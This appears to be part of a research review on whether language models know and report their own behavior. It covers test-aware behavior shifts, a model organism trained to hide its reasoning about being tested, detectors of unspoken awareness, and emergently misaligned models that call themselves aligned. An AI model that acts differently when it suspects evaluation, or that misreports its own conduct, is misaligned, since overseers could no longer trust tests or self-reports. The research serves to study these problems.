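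Other experiments tell the model that it is in a test. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), an explicit safety-test cue made four models refuse more harmful requests in English and five Indian languages. Because the cue was in the prompt, the models didn't have to recognize the test themselves. Nayan and colleagues' results show why such experiments need a contrasting cue. Across 35 models, telling the model that a grader would assess its response lowered average compliance with harmful requests from 18.0 to 13.2 percent, but telling it that the situation was real lowered compliance to 12.2 percent. If the researchers had tried only the grader cue, they might have concluded that the models complied less because of the test.

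More direct evidence comes from a model organism, which is a model that researchers train to have some property so that they can study it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* used one that behaves differently in tests, and separated a direction that represents the situation from one that represents the choice of action. Steering along the situation direction increased the test behavior without a proportional increase in statements about being tested. This shows that a model trained to react to tests can react more strongly than its statements suggest. When the model did make such statements, they reinforced the change in behavior.

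### A marker for unspoken recognition

A researcher can check whether a detector finds unverbalized awareness only if they know which prompts the model recognized as tests. Asking the model changes the prompt, and knowing that a question came from a benchmark doesn't show whether the model recognized it as a test. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the section sign, §, to its answer whenever it judges that it is being tested.

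Donnelly and colleagues first trained the model on about 164,000 synthetic documents about X100, a fictional family of models that use the sign in this way. The model then used the sign, but it also reasoned at length about whether it was in a test. The researchers had another model delete those passages from the reasoning, then trained the original model to prefer the edited versions. In the main experiments, the system prompt identified the model as an X100.

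| | Exam questions (MMLU) | Harmful requests (HarmBench) | Real user conversations (WildChat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original model remarks that this looks like a test question** | 34.5% | 0.5% | 7.5% |
| **Original model remarks that the user may be testing it** | 0.0% | 14.0% | 9.5% |
| **Trained model adds §** | 99.7% | 5.0% | 14.8% |
| **Trained model adds § when told this is an evaluation** | 99.9% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
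| **Trained model adds § when told this is not an evaluation** | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The last two rows show that the sign is connected to the idea of evaluation, not only to layout. When it isn't told that it is in an evaluation, however, the model mostly marks prompts that look like exam questions. Its use of the sign correlated at 0.42 with the original model's remarks about test questions and at −0.09 with its remarks about the user's intentions. The sign therefore hardly tracks the suspicion that a user is testing the model's conduct, which is the kind of recognition that matters most for safety tests. The model also rarely used the sign in tasks with tools, even when told that it was in an evaluation.

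Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict § from activations recorded before the model wrote it. They built every detector on the original model, so none could depend on what § had come to mean. They used three types of detector: linear probes; the Jacobian Lens, which translates activations into the words they make more likely; and an Activation Oracle, a copy of the model trained to answer questions about activations. The table gives the chance that the best detector of each type scored a marked prompt above an unmarked one. Random guessing would give 0.50.

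| | WildChat | Reasoning puzzles (BBH) | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Linear probe** | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| **Jacobian Lens** | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| **Activation Oracle** | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

EvalAwareBench contains tasks with adjustable signs of testing, and Triggers contains Abdelnabi and Salem's harmful requests. The puzzle scores are less impressive than they look, because the first word of those prompts, either "Answer" or "Make", is enough to predict the sign with a score of 0.97. The table also shows only the best of many detectors, so its scores are higher than the methods would get on new data.

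Recognition may leave a trace in the activations even when detectors perform poorly. The detectors may respond to a general idea of evaluation while the sign tracks exam questions, or the model may decide only later, as it reasons. One probe direction had a median score of just 0.49 at predicting the sign, yet steering along it raised the sign's rate on HarmBench from 5 to 41 percent. Similarly, Heidari and colleagues found that their probe barely predicted statements but could increase them through steering. A direction can therefore affect an output without predicting well when that output will occur.

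### Trained and natural silence

The sign is closer to a report of self-knowledge than to a use of it, because the model was trained to use the sign to mean "I am being tested". The model now makes that statement in code instead of words, which Donnelly and colleagues acknowledge when they call the sign an explicit proxy. The experiment therefore provides labels for testing detectors, but it isn't an example of a model that reacts to a test without saying that it noticed.

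The cause of the model's silence is also known. Donnelly and colleagues removed the statements and rewarded the model for leaving them out, much as Cywiński and colleagues trained models to conceal a secret. A model that falls silent without such training may never have formed a statement, perhaps because its recognition of the test is too weak or because it writes down less of its reasoning. A detector that works on the trained model could fail on these cases, and vice versa.

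An earlier model organism shows how much training affects whether a model mentions being tested. Hua and colleagues trained it to add type hints, which label kinds of data in Python code, during evaluations, but did not train it to keep quiet about them. According to *Measuring non verbalised eval awareness by implanting eval*, it normally mentions the test in nearly all the cases where it adds extra hints. Substantial unverbalized awareness appeared when the prompt told it to answer immediately without reasoning, but that instruction also removed the reasoning in which it would normally mention the test.

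### Is this a double dissociation?

Knecht and colleagues changed models' statements about being tested with little effect on behavior, while Deckenbach and colleagues changed behavior without producing such statements. Together, these results do not establish a double dissociation, which requires running both interventions on one model. Neither study did this, and they measured behavior in different ways. Knecht and colleagues also wrote or deleted the statements themselves, so the change in statements was their intervention, not the model's response to one.

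Feng and colleagues come closer, because they measured both refusals and statements about testing in QwQ-32B. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks, holding 1,000 neurons at fixed values sharply reduced these statements but left refusals almost unchanged. Holding more neurons fixed reduced refusals too. The single-signal account can explain this if a statement needs a stronger signal than a refusal does.

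A double dissociation still needs an intervention that reduces the reaction to tests but leaves the statements in place. Feng and colleagues' method suggests one. A researcher could remove only the neurons' effect along the refusal direction, then check whether QwQ-32B still mentions tests as often as before. They would also have to measure refusals of similar requests in ordinary conversations, because only the difference between the two settings shows a reaction to being tested. The evidence would form a double dissociation for this self-fact in one model if this intervention shrank the difference while the statements continued, and fixing the 1,000 neurons removed the statements while preserving the difference.

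## Do reports and actions draw on the same representation?

A model's reports and actions can disagree because they depend on different information inside the model. They can also disagree when they depend on the same information, as in the example with two thresholds. Researchers can rarely tell which is true from outputs alone, so some now change a model internally and measure both its reports and actions after each change.

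### Four accounts

Suppose the garlic model leaves garlic out of its recipes but doesn't report doing so. There are at least four possible explanations for what is happening inside it.

| Account | How it explains the garlic model | What interventions should do |
|---|---|---|
| **One signal, two thresholds** | The signal for "I avoid garlic" is strong enough to affect recipes but too weak to produce a report | Push reports and recipes in the same direction, if they affect either |
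| **Two stores** | Training changed the information behind the recipes but not the information behind the reports | Change either one and leave the other exactly as it was |
| **One store, two routes** | The model represents the fact once, but the fact doesn't reach the processing that produces reports | Change both if they alter the fact, or only one if they alter a route |
| **Generic self-description** | The model describes a typical AI assistant, whatever it does itself | Have no effect on reports if they alter only the habit |

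The one-signal account is the easiest to refute. If it is correct and the thresholds stay fixed, no intervention on the signal can make the model both more likely to say that it avoids garlic and more likely to cook with it.

It is hard to tell whether a model has two stores of self-knowledge or one store with separate routes to reports and actions, because a researcher could change the report alone in either case. Retraining could help, as with the definitions of "I". If a model is retrained to use garlic in its recipes but still says that it avoids garlic, that favors two stores, unless the retraining changed only the route from the store to the recipes.

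When a model behaves like a typical assistant, a generic self-description will be accurate and therefore hard to detect. Models whose behavior has become unusual provide a better test.

### Self-reports under emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment produces such models, because broadly harmful behavior makes a standard claim to be helpful and harmless false.

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested whether models' self-descriptions change when fine-tuning changes their behavior. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then fine-tuned the resulting models on correct answers or secure code.

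To measure harmfulness, they gave each model 320 provocative prompts, collected ten answers to each and scored only the most harmful one. To measure self-assessment, they had the models rate themselves, choose between labels such as "aligned" and "misaligned", or answer an unrelated question in one of two languages, each standing for a label. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and these are the averages for the three model sizes.

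| | Harmfulness | Self-rated misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| **Original models** | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| **After wrong trivia answers** | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| **After insecure code** | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| **Trivia models after correction** | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| **Code models after correction** | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across all 15 models, self-ratings correlated with harmfulness at 0.79. This is strong evidence that the models were not repeating a fixed, generic self-description, which would have stayed the same as their behavior changed.

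But the models may have known nothing about their own answers. Training on wrong answers may make a model more likely to write as a malicious character, which would both give harmful advice and call itself harmful. The strength of that character would then be a single signal affecting both measures. Vaugrante and colleagues did not examine the models' activations, and they acknowledge that the models may have learned to describe themselves as misaligned without introspection.

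After correction, the trivia models were on average more harmful than the code models but rated themselves as less misaligned. A single signal with the same thresholds in every model can't produce both differences. But the researchers did not test this comparison, and the two kinds of corrective training may have changed how readily the models criticize themselves.

### Harmful models that call themselves aligned

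Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found a much larger mismatch. They fine-tuned six copies of Qwen 2.5 32B, each on a different narrow set of harmful examples. They then gave each model descriptions of two AI systems, one clearly aligned and one clearly misaligned, and asked which one it resembled more. The harmfulness figures give the share of 350 questions for which at least one of ten answers was harmful.

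| Training data | Harmful in ten runs | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| **Risky financial, extreme sports or bad medical advice** | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| **Insecure code** | 65% | 0% |
| **Security** | 97% | 0% |
| **Legal** | 92% | 0% |

Weckauff and colleagues call the models in the top row "coherent" and the other three "inverted". The inverted models seem to have a false belief about themselves, separate from whatever makes them harmful. But the inverted models also rated their own misalignment at 0.28 to 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model. A single signal could explain both results if it were strong enough to raise these ratings but too weak to make a model choose the misaligned description.

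The scoring could also hide a weak signal, because the researchers repeated each of 150 comparisons ten times and counted only the majority choice. A model that chose the misaligned description in one run out of ten would almost certainly score 0 percent.

The insecure-code model may have answered correctly. The question was about its "typical behaviour", but the harmfulness figure is based on the worst of ten answers. A model with a 10 percent chance of answering harmfully each time has about a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of giving at least one harmful answer in ten. Nine in ten of its answers would still be harmless, so it would resemble the aligned system more. The rate for single answers could be higher than 10 percent, because some questions lead to harmful answers more reliably than others, but it was below the ten-run rate in all six models.

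The security model is harder to reconcile with a single signal. It was at least as harmful over ten runs as the coherent models, so a signal strong enough to make it that harmful should also have made it choose the misaligned description. Either its threshold for calling itself misaligned was higher, or some of its harmful behavior came from something that doesn't affect its self-assessment. However, the harm rates are so close to 100 percent that they are a poor way to rank the models.

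### Recognizing one's own harmful answers

In another test, each model was given one of its own earlier answers and an alternative, and picked the one it would be more likely to produce. The insecure-code model picked its own answer 97 percent of the time when that answer was harmless, but only 14 percent of the time when it was highly harmful. A failure to recognize its own answers can't explain the 14 percent, because guessing should give about 50 percent.

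However, each choice paired a model's own answer with an alternative, and one of the two was always harmful and the other harmless. A model that always picked the harmless text would therefore claim all of its harmless answers and none of its harmful ones. The insecure-code model came close to doing this. The model trained on risky financial advice did nearly the opposite, claiming 99 percent of its highly harmful answers and, at best, about half of its harmless ones.

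The test therefore largely repeats the choice between two descriptions, with sample answers in their place. The 14 percent could come from a single signal below the threshold for choosing the harmful option, or from a separately stored false belief. A researcher could test recognition itself by pairing each harmful answer with an equally harmful one from another model.

Llama 3.1 70B, trained on the same six sets, gave less extreme results. The coherent versions chose the misaligned description 95, 81 and 76 percent of the time, and the inverted versions 1, 10 and 14 percent. The inverted versions claimed between 25 and 41 percent of their highly harmful answers. These intermediate figures are more consistent with a signal that varies in strength than with a sharp division between two kinds of self-image.

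A model's answer may also depend on whether the question resembles its training. Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, asked fine-tuned models "Who are you?" 100 times. Most gave many different, often false, identities. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code still identified itself correctly, except when told to respond in a Python string. A model trained on insecure code might similarly call itself aligned in ordinary prose because its harmful tendency is less active there. If so, its reports and actions could draw on the same representation and still disagree, because the two tests activate it to different degrees.

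### Changing behavior by training on self-reports

Training a model on statements about itself can change its choices, as the definitions of "I" did. Tagade and colleagues found a similar effect in emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4.1 on unpopular aesthetic preferences, which also causes emergent misalignment. Mixing self-reports into the training data reduced misalignment more than mixing in ordinary harmless examples did. But training on self-reports collected from misaligned models transferred at least as much misalignment as training on the original data.

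The transfer has a simpler explanation, however. A misaligned model's account of itself may contain harmful opinions, so a model trained on it could learn to write harmful text without learning anything about itself. One test would be to train a model on the same opinions attributed to another AI system. If the misalignment still transferred, the opinions would be enough to explain it.

Tagade and colleagues also trained models to distinguish their own summaries of news articles from Claude's. When GPT-4.1 received this training before the harmful data, misalignment was lower on all four of their measures, while other harmless training improved some measures and worsened others. Training with randomly labeled summaries instead made models more misaligned after harmful training.

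After GPT-4.1 had undergone harmful training, training it to recognize summaries reduced its average misalignment from 0.49 to nearly its original level, but so did training it on general knowledge questions. Together, these experiments are evidence that reports and actions don't draw on completely separate representations, but they don't prove that both draw on the same one.

### What orthogonal directions mean

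Weckauff and colleagues also compared their models' activations during the two tasks. They calculated one direction that separates harmful answers from harmless ones, and another that separates self-assessments as misaligned from self-assessments as aligned. The two directions were nearly at right angles in all six models. The researchers suggest that the models encode harmful behavior and self-assessment independently.

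The cosine of the angle between two directions is the usual measure of how closely they align. For directions **a** and **b** of length 1, it is **a** · **b**, the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, −1 if they point opposite ways, and 0 if they are orthogonal.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are nearly orthogonal. The cosine between two random directions in *d* dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√*d*. With 5,120 dimensions, as in Qwen 2.5 32B, the standard deviation is about 0.014, so 95 percent of random pairs have a cosine between about −0.03 and 0.03. A cosine near zero therefore shows only that the two directions a researcher found have little in common.

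The harmfulness and self-assessment directions could have little in common because the tests used different formats. The harmfulness direction came from free-text answers on sensitive topics, while the self-assessment direction came from numbers, labels and answers in a designated language. The researchers averaged the activations over the words of each answer, so a probe for self-assessment could succeed by detecting which label the model had just written. Such a probe would be nearly orthogonal to a probe for harmful prose even if the same signal had determined both answers.

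Format could also explain why probes trained on one task did not reliably work on the other. The researchers could check this by comparing the directions for two self-assessment formats, such as numerical ratings and choices of language. If those directions are also nearly orthogonal, the low cosine between behavior and self-assessment is weak evidence of separate knowledge.

Orthogonal directions can carry identical information. Suppose **a** and **b** are orthogonal directions of length 1, and a signal of strength *s* adds *s***a** + *s***b** to the activations. Probes along **a** and **b** both read *s*, so their readings always agree even though the cosine between the directions is 0. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) proves more generally that knowing whether two directions are orthogonal provides no information about whether the quantities read along them are statistically dependent.

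Changing one direction can also change another that is orthogonal to it, because later layers can mix them. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) examined orthogonal directions that control whether a model refuses a request. Intervening on either direction changed how strongly the other was present in the network. Researchers therefore need to intervene on each direction and measure the effect on both reports and actions.

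### Steering reports and behavior separately

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) did this for risk-taking in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, OLMo 3 and Ministral 3.

They measured behavior with the card-turning game from *The Personality Illusion* and a game in which the model decides how many times to pump up a balloon that earns more with each pump but may burst. For self-report, they used a Big Five questionnaire, which never mentions risk, and scored it for the personality profile associated with risk-taking in people. They also used DOSPERT, which asks how likely the respondent is to do each of 30 risky things. They measured the probability the model gave to each possible answer, so they could detect shifts too small to change the answer itself.

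They built steering directions in nine ways, which fall into four groups. Each direction came from a contrast, such as the difference in average activations between an instruction to take risks and an instruction to avoid them. They added the same direction to the same layers during the games and the questionnaires, which were in separate prompts.

The table gives median effects, in units of the standard deviation of the effects of random directions on the same model and measure. The researchers counted an effect as clear if it differed from the average random effect by more than 3.5 of these units in the intended direction.

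| Source of the steering direction | Effect on behavior | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| **Instructions to take or avoid risk in a game** | 6.2 | 6.9 on the Big Five, 33.4 on DOSPERT |
| **The model's own choices in a game** | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| **Descriptions of a risk-taking person** | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| **Big Five personality descriptions** | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Steering with directions from the model's own choices had a clear effect in all 16 tests of behavior but little effect on self-reports. Steering with directions from the two kinds of personal description had a clear effect in 31 of 40 tests of self-report but in none of 40 tests of behavior. Stronger steering did not remove this difference.

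This is a double dissociation between two measures in the same models, which is evidence against the explanation that both measures depend on one signal with fixed thresholds. A threshold is unlikely to have hidden a shared effect, because the researchers measured changes in probability as well as final answers.

Directions derived from instructions seemed to be an exception, since they affected both measures. But one of the instructions, "Flip as many cards as possible", is a request for a large number as well as for risk. The researchers built twelve control directions from contrasts with no mention of risk, such as "Always turn over many cards" and "Always turn over few cards". A control direction by itself changed behavior in the card game more than the direction from the risk instruction did.

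Removing the twelve control directions from the instruction directions left only 32 percent of the effect on behavior, and that effect was no longer clear at any strength. About two-thirds of the effect on self-reports remained. So none of the nine methods produced a direction that clearly changed both behavior and self-reports through a general attitude to risk.

### Removing the overlap

The directions that changed behavior were nearly orthogonal to those that changed self-reports, but a small overlap can still matter. In one test, removing 5 percent of an instruction direction's length eliminated 59 percent of its effect.

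Kocielnik and colleagues therefore removed from each direction everything it shared with the directions for the other measure. The own-choice directions kept 92 percent of their effect on behavior, and the instruction directions kept 97 percent of theirs. This is much better evidence of separation than the low cosines, because it shows that the effects depended very little on the overlap.

They then removed directions from the model's activations at every layer, which also blocks anything later layers compute along those directions. This had larger effects. With the own-choice directions removed, instruction directions had only 29 percent of their usual effect on self-reports. Reports and behavior may therefore depend on some of the same later processing, even though different directions control them.

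That shared processing may have nothing to do with risk. When the researchers removed the twelve control directions from the model, steering no longer changed its self-reports as intended, whereas removing twelve random directions had almost no effect. The control directions represent things such as large quantities and rating formats, so removing them may have disrupted how the model produces numerical answers. If so, reports and behavior start from different information and only later share a way of producing answers, whereas in the account with one store and two routes, the shared part would come first.

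### Making reports and actions disagree

Kocielnik and colleagues also combined directions. If **B** is a direction that changes behavior and **S** is one that changes self-reports, the combination points along

(1 − β)**B** + *s*β**S**,

where β sets how much **S** contributes and *s* is 1 or −1. With *s* = 1, both parts push toward risk. With *s* = −1, **B** pushes the model to take more risks while **S** pushes it to describe itself as more cautious. They tried values of β from 0.3 to 0.7 and applied each combination in both directions.

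When both parts pushed in the same direction, reports and behavior moved together in 91 percent of cases. When the parts pushed in opposite directions, reports and behavior moved in opposite directions in 69 to 89 percent of cases, depending on the model. These figures exclude combinations in which **S** alone did not change the questionnaire score as intended. Including them lowers the overall rate of opposite movement from 77 to 70.5 percent.

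This result mostly follows from the effects of the separate directions. If **B** affects only behavior and **S** affects only self-reports, **B** − **S** should move the two in opposite directions. The combinations add evidence that little in these models corrects a mismatch between reports and behavior. The largest gap was in Ministral, where opposite movement was 29 percentage points rarer than joint movement. The gap was larger when **B** also slightly moved self-reports in the same direction as behavior, so that the two measures were weakly connected.

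### What steering can and cannot show

Causal intervention adds evidence that either a model's reports or its actions can change without the other changing. It doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction the researcher changed. For example, a direction that suppresses the word "garlic" would remove garlic from any model's recipes, even if the model had never learned to avoid it.

The own-choice directions may also represent something narrower than an attitude to risk. To build them for the card game, the researchers contrasted games in which the model preferred to turn over many cards with games in which it preferred to turn over few. When applied to the other game, these directions had only 7 percent as much effect as directions built for it. They may therefore represent "this layout favors more cards" rather than "I like to take risks". If so, a personality questionnaire is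 the wrong test of whether the model can report what changed, and the experiment fails the information criterion of Shanks and St. John.

A question about the card game itself would match better, but the game already consists of asking the model how many cards it would turn over. A clearer test of action would have the model turn over cards one at a time and see the results.

The measurements also have weaknesses. In the balloon game, the models gave only about 4 percent of their probability to the valid answers, so the scores depend on a small part of the models' possible output. For DOSPERT, dividing by the effects of random directions was supposed to make the models more comparable but made them less so. The 33.4 in the table is therefore less reliable than the other figures.

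The results are consistent with reports and actions drawing on two separate representations, but also with both drawing on a single representation that none of the nine methods reached. They are also consistent with the model giving a generic self-description, if the personality directions only changed which kind of person it described. The evidence against a shared attitude to risk is stronger, because the researchers looked for one in several ways and found none that clearly affected both measures.

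### A single direction learned from behavior

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* provides evidence in the other direction. In three experiments based on those of Betley and colleagues, the researchers trained models to prefer risky lotteries, to write insecure code, or to play a game in which they try to get a user to say a secret word. They then asked the models about these behaviors.

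The smallest adapter they used has rank 1. If **W** is a layer's original table of weights and **x** is its input, the layer with the adapter computes

**Wx** + α(**a** · **x**)**b**,

where training sets only the lists of numbers **a** and **b**, and α is a fixed scale. Whatever the input, the adapter can only push the layer's output along the direction **b**, by an amount that depends on **a** · **x**. The researchers compared a rank-1 adapter in one layer with a larger adapter in every layer, and with a single steering vector. They optimized the vector to make the desired responses from the training data more likely. The table gives the share of answers that correctly described the trained behavior.

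| | Risky choices | Insecure code | Secret word "ring" | Secret word "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Larger adapter** | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| **Rank-1 adapter** | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| **Steering vector** | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

One direction learned from examples of behavior was therefore enough to change the models' reports. This would be surprising if reports and behavior drew on entirely separate representations. In the study by Kocielnik and colleagues, by contrast, directions taken from a model's choices barely affected its reports.

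The methods differ in ways that could explain this. Training a model to favor risky lotteries changes its tendencies, while comparing its choices in different card games may only reflect differences between the games. The lottery study's questions were also closer to the behavior it measured. One asked whether the model preferred risk or safety, which is much more directly related to choosing a lottery than a Big Five questionnaire is.

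However, the scores in the table measure only self-descriptions. The researchers would also need to measure lottery choices under the same steering vector to show that one direction controls both. They could steer at several strengths and check whether choices and self-descriptions change together while descriptions of other people stay the same.

The researchers also found that the directions for risky choices and insecure code were largely separate, with cosines from −0.27 to 0.19, which they describe as near zero. In a model with 5,120 dimensions, −0.27 is about 19 standard deviations from the average for random directions, so some of these directions are probably related. However, activations usually vary much more along some directions than others, which makes moderate cosines more common than among random directions.

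The interventions are again more informative. Removing everything that the risk directions shared with the code directions left 92 to 100 percent of answers correct. Steering reports about one behavior with the directions for the other produced only 10 to 22 percent correct answers. Even that may not be an improvement, since there is no figure for the same models before steering.

These results are evidence against a general self-awareness signal that would help a model report any learned behavior. Reports and actions could still share a representation, because a model could store "I take risks" and "I write insecure code" as separate facts and use each one both to describe itself and to act.
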